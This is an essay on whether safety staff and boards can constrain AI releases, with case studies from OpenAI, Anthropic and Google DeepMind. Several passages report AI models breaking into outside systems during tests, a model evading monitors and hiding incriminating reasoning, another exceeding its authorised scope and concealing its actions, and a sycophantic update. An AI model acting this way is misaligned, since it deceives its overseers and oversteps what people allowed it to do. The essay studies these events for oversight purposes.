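# Can safety-minded insiders in charge of AI deployment actually constrain it?

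## What would it mean for an insider to constrain AI deployment?

Companies that build advanced AI models, and some government agencies that buy or run them, employ people to judge whether a model is safe to use. Some of these people took the job because they believe AI could do serious harm and hope to prevent it from inside. *Deployment* means putting an AI system to use, whether by releasing it to the public, giving it to selected customers or running it inside the organisation. A *safety-minded insider* is someone whose job in an organisation involves deployment and who is personally committed to preventing serious harm from it. The insider constrains deployment if the organisation acts differently because she is there, for example by cancelling or postponing a release, or adding a safeguard it would otherwise have skipped.

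Companies still hold much of the control over AI releases, so it matters whether safety-minded insiders can influence those decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. So far, holding back is mostly voluntary. Anthropic itself chose to pause the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), and Amodei offers only an early outline of the laws he thinks should govern the pace of AI. Some law already applies, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) sets out how the company plans to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and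 the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Even under this framework, OpenAI makes the first judgement on whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable.

### Four kinds of power

An insider may only be able to give advice, which the person who decides is free to ignore. She may be able to delay a release but not stop it for good, for instance by withholding a signature until she has seen more test results. She may hold a veto, which lets her stop a decision that others want to take. Or she may be able to appeal to someone outside the organisation, such as a regulator, a court or an independent evaluator, who can put pressure on the people in charge.

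These powers are harder to rank than the list suggests, because their strength depends on circumstances. A month's delay matters little to a company with no close rival but a great deal to one whose competitor is about to launch, so the same power can be trivial one year and close to a veto the next. The value of appealing to an outsider depends on what the outsider can do. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate the company's models and safeguards from within, under protocols that cover disputes and discussions with employees. This gives a worried employee someone to talk to who does not report to her manager, but it helps her only to the extent that OpenAI or a government acts on what the assessors find.

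It also matters whether an insider's authority is formal or real. *Formal authority* is the recognised right to make a decision, while *real authority* is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds that right. A chief executive with no time to read a long technical report will often sign whatever the adviser recommends, which gives the adviser real authority without formal authority. An officer with the formal right to veto any deployment may stop very little in practice if she depends on the product team for information and on the chief executive for her next appointment.

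### Who decides on a release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a *frontier safety framework*, a set of published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards before the company develops a model further or releases it. The frameworks have much in common technically. They differ more in how they divide responsibility for the decision to proceed, and in how much of that division the companies disclose.

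OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's procedure in detail. Before a covered model is released, staff run automated tests of its abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and improving AI itself. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. "High" means that the model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. "Critical" means that it opens a new kind of route. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reads a second report, on safeguards. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a different form of release.

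There its power ends. All final decisions belong to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person whom the chief executive designates, and those decisions include accepting whatever risk is left over. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation; OpenAI adds, for the avoidance of doubt, that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the members, for one-year terms, and it appoints the chair, who has the last word within the group. So on paper the Safety Advisory Group can advise and cannot even delay. (It may well have more real authority than that, if leadership habitually follows its advice, but the rules do not guarantee it.)

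OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee, sits above leadership and oversees safety decisions about the company's models. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. According to the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee can also halt a release, and its chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it twice formally requested a delay.

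Under OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, the company does not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Applying this rule requires someone to judge what is acceptable. For details of its deployment governance, OpenAI refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that gives the chief executive the final decision.

OpenAI began rewriting that framework in August 2026, after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for hacking, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also points to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI considers the original framework, which dates largely from December 2023, obsolete for systems that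 can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

The changes since then mostly add checks at earlier points. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, staff use and release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Earlier checks matter because a model can do damage before it reaches customers, and a review at release comes too late to prevent that.

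A reviewer also needs someone to tell her what the model can do. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which does this work, in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper is right, OpenAI's decision process could look the same as before while the people in it know less about what the models can do.

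Anthropic gives the job to a single officer. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer and giving staff a way to report possible breaches to that officer anonymously. Under those rules, the officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on deployment and informed the board before going ahead. According to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024 from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and the chief technology officer. A co-founder has a standing with the chief executive that a hired compliance officer could hardly match. But he also helps to run the business whose releases he is supposed to check, and it is difficult to tell from outside whether that role weakens the check more than his standing strengthens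 it.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around Risk Reports, which assess the risk from all its deployed models. According to its public log of later changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company has given the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management, the right to request outside review of these reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic also notes there that it remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it. The log does not show whether the chief executive and the officer still approve releases together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers an earlier checkpoint, a review before a model goes into internal use.

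It is harder to tell who decides on releases at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has reached one of the listed capability levels may go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. The same check applies to high-risk uses inside Google if the worry is that a model might undermine human control or greatly accelerate AI research, but not if the worry is misuse. The framework's three-sentence section on governance names no person or office. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability, which seems fair. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) partly fills the gap by identifying Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves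 model releases. A separate council of senior managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company, has an advisory role on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence.

Google's reviewers may also consider what other companies have already released. If an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is publicly available, they can treat the extra risk from Google's own model as low. OpenAI allows itself a similar adjustment, but only if it acknowledges the change publicly and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Under rules like these, an insider who objects to a release has to argue against her colleagues' plans and also account for what a competitor has already released.

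### A test with four steps

An organisation chart can settle who has formal authority. It cannot show whether an insider changes anything, because that depends on what would have happened without her. The difference between the two outcomes is her *counterfactual effect*. Consider a deployment that really is dangerous. She changes the outcome only if all of the following are true:

1. She learns of the risk in time.
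2. She judges it serious and says so.
3. She prevails.
4. The deployment would otherwise have gone ahead.

Each step presupposes the ones before it, so the chance that she changes the outcome is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(change) = P(learns) × P(objects, given that she learns) × P(prevails, given that she objects) × P(it would otherwise have gone ahead, given that she prevails)

Some invented numbers show how this behaves. Suppose that she learns of the risk in time in 70% of cases, objects in 60% of those, wins 40% of the arguments she starts, and that half of the deployments she stops would otherwise have gone ahead. Then:

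0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.084

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 dangerous deployments, an insider hears about 700 in time, objects to 420 of those and stops 168. Somebody else would have stopped 84 of the 168 anyway, so she changes the outcome in the other 84, or about one case in twelve. None of the rates at these four steps (70%, 60%, 40% and 50%) looks terrible by itself. Counting every deployment she stopped would credit her with twice the effect she had.

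Now give her a stronger post, so that her chance of prevailing doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. The result doubles as well, to 0.168. But suppose that the post also changes her. She has more to lose, she sees more of the commercial pressure, she saves her objections for the cases that she is sure of, and her readiness to object falls by half, from 0.6 to 0.3. Then:

0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.084

The insider now wins most of her arguments and will probably feel more influential than before, but she changes no more outcomes than she did as a junior adviser. We therefore need to ask how a post changes the person who holds it, as well as how much power it carries.

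By the same arithmetic, even if nobody could override her veto and everything else stayed as in the first example, she would change only 21% of outcomes. In the other 79%, she would not have heard in time, would not have objected, or would have vetoed something that would have been stopped anyway. A veto may also make her less likely to hear in time, since a product team that fears a refusal has a reason to tell her less.

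The last two steps also tend to conflict. An insider wins most easily when her colleagues already share her doubts, which is also when someone else might well have acted. Suppose, again with invented figures, that she wins 40 arguments, 30 among colleagues who were already uneasy and 10 against firm resistance. If two thirds of the easy cases would have ended the same way without her, those wins changed 10 outcomes. If none of the hard cases would have, those wins also changed 10. An insider with many easy wins may therefore change fewer outcomes than one with a few hard wins.

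The formula can never give a negative number, but an insider can do harm. If colleagues relax because she has signed off, they may let through a deployment they would otherwise have stopped. In the first example, 30 such cases would cut her net effect from 84 outcomes to 54. "Without her" is also ambiguous. A company deciding whether to create a safety post should compare the insider with leaving the post unfilled. A person deciding whether to accept the post should compare herself with whoever would take it instead. If that person is nearly as careful, she may make little difference even when the post matters a lot.

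### Why the effect is hard to measure

We can't read these probabilities directly off the public record, because an insider's most valuable work may leave no trace. Engineers who expect her to refuse a model with weak safeguards will strengthen the safeguards before they ask her, or will never ask. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony that, besides making two formal requests for delay, OpenAI's board committee had on many other occasions inquired about information or asked for more data before its final review. Some of those questions may have led a team to run tests that changed a release, and others may have changed nothing, but a count of formal interventions would include only the two requests for delay.

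Observers can just as easily mistake an ordinary delay for a safety constraint. A launch can slip because of software bugs or a shortage of computing power, and the company has an obvious reason to later describe the delay as caution.

Comparing organisations does not solve this problem, because cautious organisations appoint cautious people. Imagine that a company with a strong safety officer holds back one risky release in five, and a company without one holds back one in twenty. The gap probably overstates the officer's effect, because the founders hired her out of worry about AI and would presumably have held back some of those releases without her. The comparison can also understate an officer's effect. An organisation that creates its first safety post after a scandal probably has worse problems than its peers, so whoever takes the post may look ineffective by comparison even if she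 is good at the job.

One could instead compare a single company before and after it appoints a safety-minded insider. That keeps the founders the same, but the appointment may change how everyone else behaves. Colleagues may test more carefully because they know she will check. They may also test less carefully, because checking is now her job or because having appointed her makes them feel entitled to take more liberties elsewhere, which psychologists call moral licensing. In either case, the company proposes different releases than it would have without her, so her record of approvals and refusals does not measure her effect.

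The rules also rarely stay the same long enough for such a comparison. Anthropic's log lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions of its framework in just under two years. With so few companies and major releases, and rules that change every few months, statistics will not settle much.

That leaves a small amount of evidence about particular decisions, mostly from people who took part in them. Kolter described the two delays while testifying in Musk v. Altman. Court testimony deserves more weight than a press release, but as an OpenAI board member he also has reasons to portray his committee as active.

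## Have safety staff stopped or delayed AI releases?

Besides the two delays Kolter described, eight decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic are well enough known to examine. In six, the company held back a model or stopped work on one. In the other two, it went ahead although staff had complained about the testing or had doubts about the result. Most of the details come from the companies or from journalists who interviewed people there, so accounts in which the company was careful are probably overrepresented.

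### Decisions before 2026

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its language model, in the spring of 2022 and kept it from the public for about a year. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 essay, the company explained that it had prioritized safety research on the model over a launch, and that it began to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. The founders, who had left OpenAI partly over safety, ran the company and could make this decision themselves. Anthropic lost a lot by waiting, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became the company most people associated with AI. The example shows that safety-minded people can hold back a release when they are the management, but it is much weaker evidence about insiders who have to persuade management.

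OpenAI's safety staff were in that weaker position in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that July that the company had squeezed safety tests of a new model, GPT-4o, into about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before anyone knew the results. Members of the safety team complained of the pressure. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. It released the model on 13 May, one day before Google's annual developer conference, so it was under outside pressure to move quickly. The staff did not get enough time to find out whether more testing would have changed the outcome. It might not have, since the safety assessment OpenAI published in August 2024 rated GPT-4o medium risk, and the company's rules at the time allowed it to release a model with that rating.

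OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, although some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published a week later, OpenAI explained why it had gone ahead. The automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. The testers had mostly described a problem of tone, and the company had no launch test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the evaluation and trial results and decided to launch.

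By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It conceded that launching had been the wrong decision, and promised to treat bad behaviour, including deception, as a reason to block a launch even when the other figures look good. In the four-step test, the testers noticed a problem and spoke up but lost at the third step, where they had only a feeling to set against numbers that favoured launching. OpenAI was embarrassed and had to withdraw the model hastily, but it was still able to withdraw it.

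It could not have done so with the open-weight model it postponed three months later, because after release anyone could have downloaded the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announcing that the launch planned for the following week would have to wait for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". He did not know how long this would take. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he added, as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

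The delay lasted about three weeks, until 5 August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as they could make them in biology and hacking, and judged that even these stayed below the company's High threshold. This testing makes Altman's explanation more credible, but the delay may have had other causes. Aidan Clark, who led the project, said the team wanted a model it could be proud of on every dimension, which is a broader aim than safety. Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, had just released a powerful open model, which might have led OpenAI either to hurry or to spend longer improving its own. This was also the second postponement, and Altman had attributed the first to an unexpected research result. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* gathers more than a dozen press reports on the July delay,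 but most repeat Altman's explanation, so they add little evidence for it. This evidence doesn't identify anyone who objected to the release, and Altman announced the delay as the company's decision.

### Mythos and Astra

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at hacking, to selected organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that a safer version followed in June, so most customers waited about two months. At that launch, Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative". The cost of the delay is hard to estimate because a company can still sell a restricted model to some of its most valuable customers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) notes that regulators were taking an interest in Mythos because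 of its capabilities. As in 2022, those who favoured caution seem to have been in charge, including the manager responsible for the product.

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 began with an accident in July, when models it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not find out until a week later (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*), so no insider could have objected in time. Its monitoring had not covered the model that escaped because, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters, the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin).

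Once OpenAI knew, it stopped the research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, and then decided case by case which runs could resume. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in, and that it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

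In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of any model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. When Fortune (2026) reported this in July, outside experts were already arguing that the Hugging Face break-in might have crossed that threshold. In August, OpenAI halted only some of its work. By its own account of 18 August, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and left many Astra workloads waiting for more secure systems.

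OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run, a substantial expense, though much less than a fifth of all the company's computing. The delay to Astra also affected OpenAI's business of selling AI for cyber defence, which Forlini reports the company regards as a critical source of revenue.

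It is harder to say who objected, because OpenAI's announcements attribute the decision to the evaluations and the break-in and name no employee who demanded a pause. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", but he was describing a decision already made. Under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive makes such decisions.

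The new procedures let lower-ranking staff pause an activity without first proving that the danger is real, which they could not do before. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fortune (2026) describes that pause as immediate. However, this power covers training and testing, and gives these staff no say over releases.

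On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, after further tests, that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Two days later, and 27 days after the first warning, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra with added protections. Only a small group, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, got access to Astra's full hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists other safeguards, including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. OpenAI also agreed to monitor every outside use in which Astra operates tools, which takes significant computing power. Forlini reports that in one test of hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5%, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

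The same document reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, which might have justified a longer delay. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI's testers instructed it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI replies that these results come mostly from tests in which people told the model to hide. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. This partly answers the concern, but the flags come from monitoring, and a model that is better at avoiding monitors might draw fewer flags for that reason alone. If anyone at OpenAI pressed this objection, it did not lead to a longer delay. The safety process did delay the release by a few weeks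 and produce a long list of safeguards, some of which OpenAI would probably have skipped a year earlier.

### Anthropic's case against pausing

On 14 August, a week after OpenAI slowed Astra, Anthropic argued that it did not need to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Anthropic based its argument on a 186-page risk report. Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards, because they prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports the same condition, that a pause is unnecessary as long as the safeguards hold.

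A company that has reduced a risk by other means does have less reason to pause, but it is hard to know whether the risk has been reduced. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that summer. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. The institute ran its tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, and Anthropic's claim was about what happens with safeguards on, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Still, Anthropic had just been surprised by its own models and should be modest about how well it can predict them.

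Anthropic had a second argument available. In February it had withdrawn an earlier commitment to pause, partly on the ground that if one developer stops while less careful ones carry on, the world may end up less safe. The two arguments have quite different consequences for an insider. If Anthropic declines to pause because its safeguards work, an employee can change its mind by showing that they don't. If it declines because others would overtake it, her evidence about the safeguards may not matter much, since the others will still be there. (As its pause in general releases shows, Anthropic was not opposed to holding back in every case.)

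From outside, we can't tell whether anyone at Anthropic wanted a pause in August and was overruled. Perhaps the staff agreed that the safeguards were good enough, and no one had a reason to seek a pause. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last and how robust they are will depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. The difficulty of verification especially matters for Anthropic's argument, because only people inside the company can check most of its claims.

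### The second pause and the cancelled model

On 20 September, about a month after its August improvements, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face break-in had proved insufficient. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause. OpenAI reacted much faster than in July, when it took a week to notice the problem. The monitoring it introduced in August may be part of the reason.

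Here, too, an incident started the process, and no named employee had to persuade others to pause. The pause led to tighter controls. According to OpenAI, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The 11-day pause may not have been long enough. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another outside evaluator, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents.

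During this second pause, on 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Of the eight decisions, this one looks most like safety staff stopping a release. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and might have announced it at its developer conference on 29 September. Researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The report drew on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

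Jain gave two reasons. In evaluations, the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within the scope a user had authorised and at truthfully reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). It used outside tools and services in ways its task did not call for, without asking permission, and tried to conceal what it had or had not done. OpenAI gave up a model that it expected to be a major improvement at working without human help and that would have powered ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

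In April 2025, people inside OpenAI also had doubts about how a model behaved, but the testers had only an impression, with no company evaluation to back it up. Jain had two evaluations with a clear comparison to the previous model, and the launch did not go ahead. This suggests that an insider's influence depends a good deal on whether the company has already agreed to measure what worries her. Two cases can't establish this, especially with a major security breach between them.

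There are also reasons to discount the cancellation as a victory for safety staff. A model that exceeds its instructions and then hides the fact is a bad product, and a sales manager might well have refused to ship it to business customers. Gangwar's account describes no dispute between Jain and anyone who wanted to launch, and OpenAI's rules did not give Jain the final decision. The commercial loss was smaller than "cancelled" suggests, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. By November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers waited at most about two months longer for a new flagship than originally planned. The delay did more good if OpenAI used it to fix the deception than if it merely moved on to the next model. The best evidence on that would be GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 failed.

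### What else could explain the decisions of 2026?

The Hugging Face break-in is the most obvious explanation other than the influence of safety staff. OpenAI said its new measures were part of a wider tightening as models grow more capable and, in the wording of Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), "not simply a reaction" to the break-in. But two weeks later a company spokesperson told reporters that Astra was late "because everything was paused after Hugging Face" and because OpenAI then took extra time over safety. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the incident had started a broader shift in thinking at the AI laboratories.

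OpenAI's conduct earlier in the year supports the same conclusion. In February it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for hacking, and a watchdog group alleged that the release broke California's AI safety law. OpenAI disputed this and said it was confident it had complied, Fortune (2026) reported. High is a lower threshold than Critical, so the comparison with Astra is imperfect. But OpenAI already had its safety staff and framework in February, and the pauses came only after July.

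I would put most of the weight for the timing of the August pause on the break-in, and rather less for its content.

Astra had no part in the break-in, and the framework would have called for restraint once the evaluations came back, regardless of what happened in July. The people who wrote that rule and designed those evaluations did so well before the accident. An accident also frightens an insider's colleagues, so a win after one is easy and earns her less credit.

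Legal and political pressure was real but harder to connect to any particular decision. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, was introduced in Congress in July after the break-in (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). A company that has to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity also has good reason to worry about lawsuits, and a documented pause would help its defence. But a White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration about the Astra delay voluntarily, and the federal process for reviewing models was also voluntary and unfinished. Fear of future lawsuits and laws may have made a pause more attractive, though nobody outside the company seems to have ordered one.

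OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing in August to sell shares to the public, so the offerings alone do not explain why one paused while the other argued that it had no need to. An offering gives a company reasons both to keep its products on schedule and to avoid a scandal, and could therefore explain either choice. Anthropic's investors also disagreed with each other. Some wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, while another told Axios that the company's warnings were credible.

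Several people in senior safety and ethics roles had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, who was head of safety systems before Jain. Freedman thought even more of its researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, the departures are a form of influence by safety staff, not a separate explanation for the pause. Employees who never win a formal review can still affect a decision if management believes they will leave over it.

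## Does a seat on the board give safety advocates control?

A board of directors usually has more formal authority than any safety officer, and can dismiss the chief executive. But directors work part-time, and most of what they know about a model comes from the managers whose plans they have to judge.

### How a board loses real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a simple model of this problem. A board and its managers face several possible projects that look alike at first, and some are bad enough that nobody would want to pick one blindly. The board has probability E of learning what each project is worth, and the managers have probability e. Either side can improve its chances by working harder, but the extra effort makes it worse off, all else equal.

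If the board is informed, it picks the project it likes best. If only the managers are informed, they propose the one they like best and the board approves it, since on average it expects to do better that way than by doing nothing. If nobody is informed, nothing happens. The expected payoffs are:

Board: EB + (1 − E)eαB − cost of the board's effort

Managers: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − cost of the managers' effort

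Here B is the board's gain from its own favourite project, and b is the managers' gain from theirs. The fractions α and β measure how far their interests agree. The board can expect αB when the managers choose, and the managers can expect βb when the board chooses.

Suppose the board learns enough to make its own choice 20% of the time (E = 0.2), and the managers learn enough to propose one 80% of the time (e = 0.8). The managers' choice goes through when they are informed and the board isn't, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. In the remaining 16% of cases, nobody knows enough to propose anything. The board has all of the formal authority, but the managers have real authority more than three times as often. If the board's preferred choice is worth 100 to it (B = 100) and the managers' choice has a 50% chance of being just as good for the board (α = 0.5), the board can expect 20 +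 32 = 52, not counting the effort it puts in.

The board could try to learn more. If E doubled to 0.4 and nothing else changed, its payoff would rise to 64. But managers who expect the board to overrule them have less reason to investigate, and if e fell to 0.6 as a result, the payoff would be 58. With these numbers, the board gains more from having managers who want what it wants. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.9, with E and e at their original values, would raise the payoff to 77.6.

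Managers can also decide how much to tell the board. In the model, they benefit from a better-informed board only if β is greater than e, so with e at 0.8, the board's favourite project would have to be worth more than 80% as much to them as their own. The directors who disagree most with management, presumably the ones a safety advocate would want there, can therefore expect to be told the least. Urgency makes this worse, because a board with little time checks less before it approves.

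The model assumes that the managers' favourite project always does the board at least some good, which fits AI safety badly because an unsafe release could be much worse than no release. If half of the managers' proposals benefited the board by 100 and the other half harmed it by 300, approving one unexamined would lose it 100 on average, so it should refuse. Aghion and Tirole consider a similar case in a footnote, where an uninformed board withholds approval until the managers show that the project is not the harmful one. An uninformed board can therefore still have some power if it is willing to say no and can check the managers' evidence, but evidence about how an AI model will behave is hard to check.

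### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI then had six directors. Two of them, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, ran the company. The others were Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. On 17 November these four dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

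Several of the people involved testified in 2026, when Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI came to trial. Toner said she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, since she was "used to the board not being very informed" (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). OpenAI had expected little of ChatGPT and called it a research preview, so its managers may not have thought the directors needed to hear about it, but at least one director knew no more than the public about the most important launch in the company's history.

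McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure, which put a nonprofit board in charge of a business, only worked if the company's leaders kept the board informed. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, described Altman as telling different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

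Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that none was required. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert witness, assumed the allegation was true and said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Murati's testimony suggests something less serious. She said that Altman and Jason Kwon, another executive, had told her different things, and that she made sure the model went through review as a precaution. She could do that because she worked at the company and could ask Kwon, while an outside director is unlikely to have known there was anything to ask about.

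The board eventually learned more because one of its members, Sutskever, also worked at the company. He collected evidence against Altman in a 52-page document (The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026)). In the model, this raised E. An informed board with formal authority should then get its way, but this one did so for only five days.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had publicly offered Altman and Brockman jobs. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified he had made contingency plans to hire them and other staff, but denied demanding Altman's return (Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Sutskever had spent months building a case against Altman, but he signed the letter too. He told the court he had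 been trying to keep the company from being destroyed, as Global News reported. He also voted to reinstate Altman.

Altman gave a different account. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, attributing his dismissal to misunderstandings and a breakdown in trust. He called it an "incredible betrayal". He said that he had been angry and at first did not want to return, and that he made it a condition that the old board be replaced by one that was "stable" and "would work with me" (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). WilmerHale, an outside law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board, partly supported him. It found in March 2024 that trust had broken down, but that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety and Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The judge in Musk's suit also accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed the claims of Musk, who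 runs a rival AI company (KTVU's *Live updates*). But the suit was about OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the outcome does not show whether Altman misled his directors.

The model doesn't account for managers and staff being able to leave, which mattered at least in this case. Aghion and Tirole do mention that a right to quit matters when the board's choice would badly hurt the people under it. OpenAI's employees stood to be hurt in this way, because they were waiting for a share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put their payout from it and their jobs at risk. The directors also gave them very little explanation. Some might have sided with the board if they had read Sutskever's document, but perhaps not, given how much they stood to lose.

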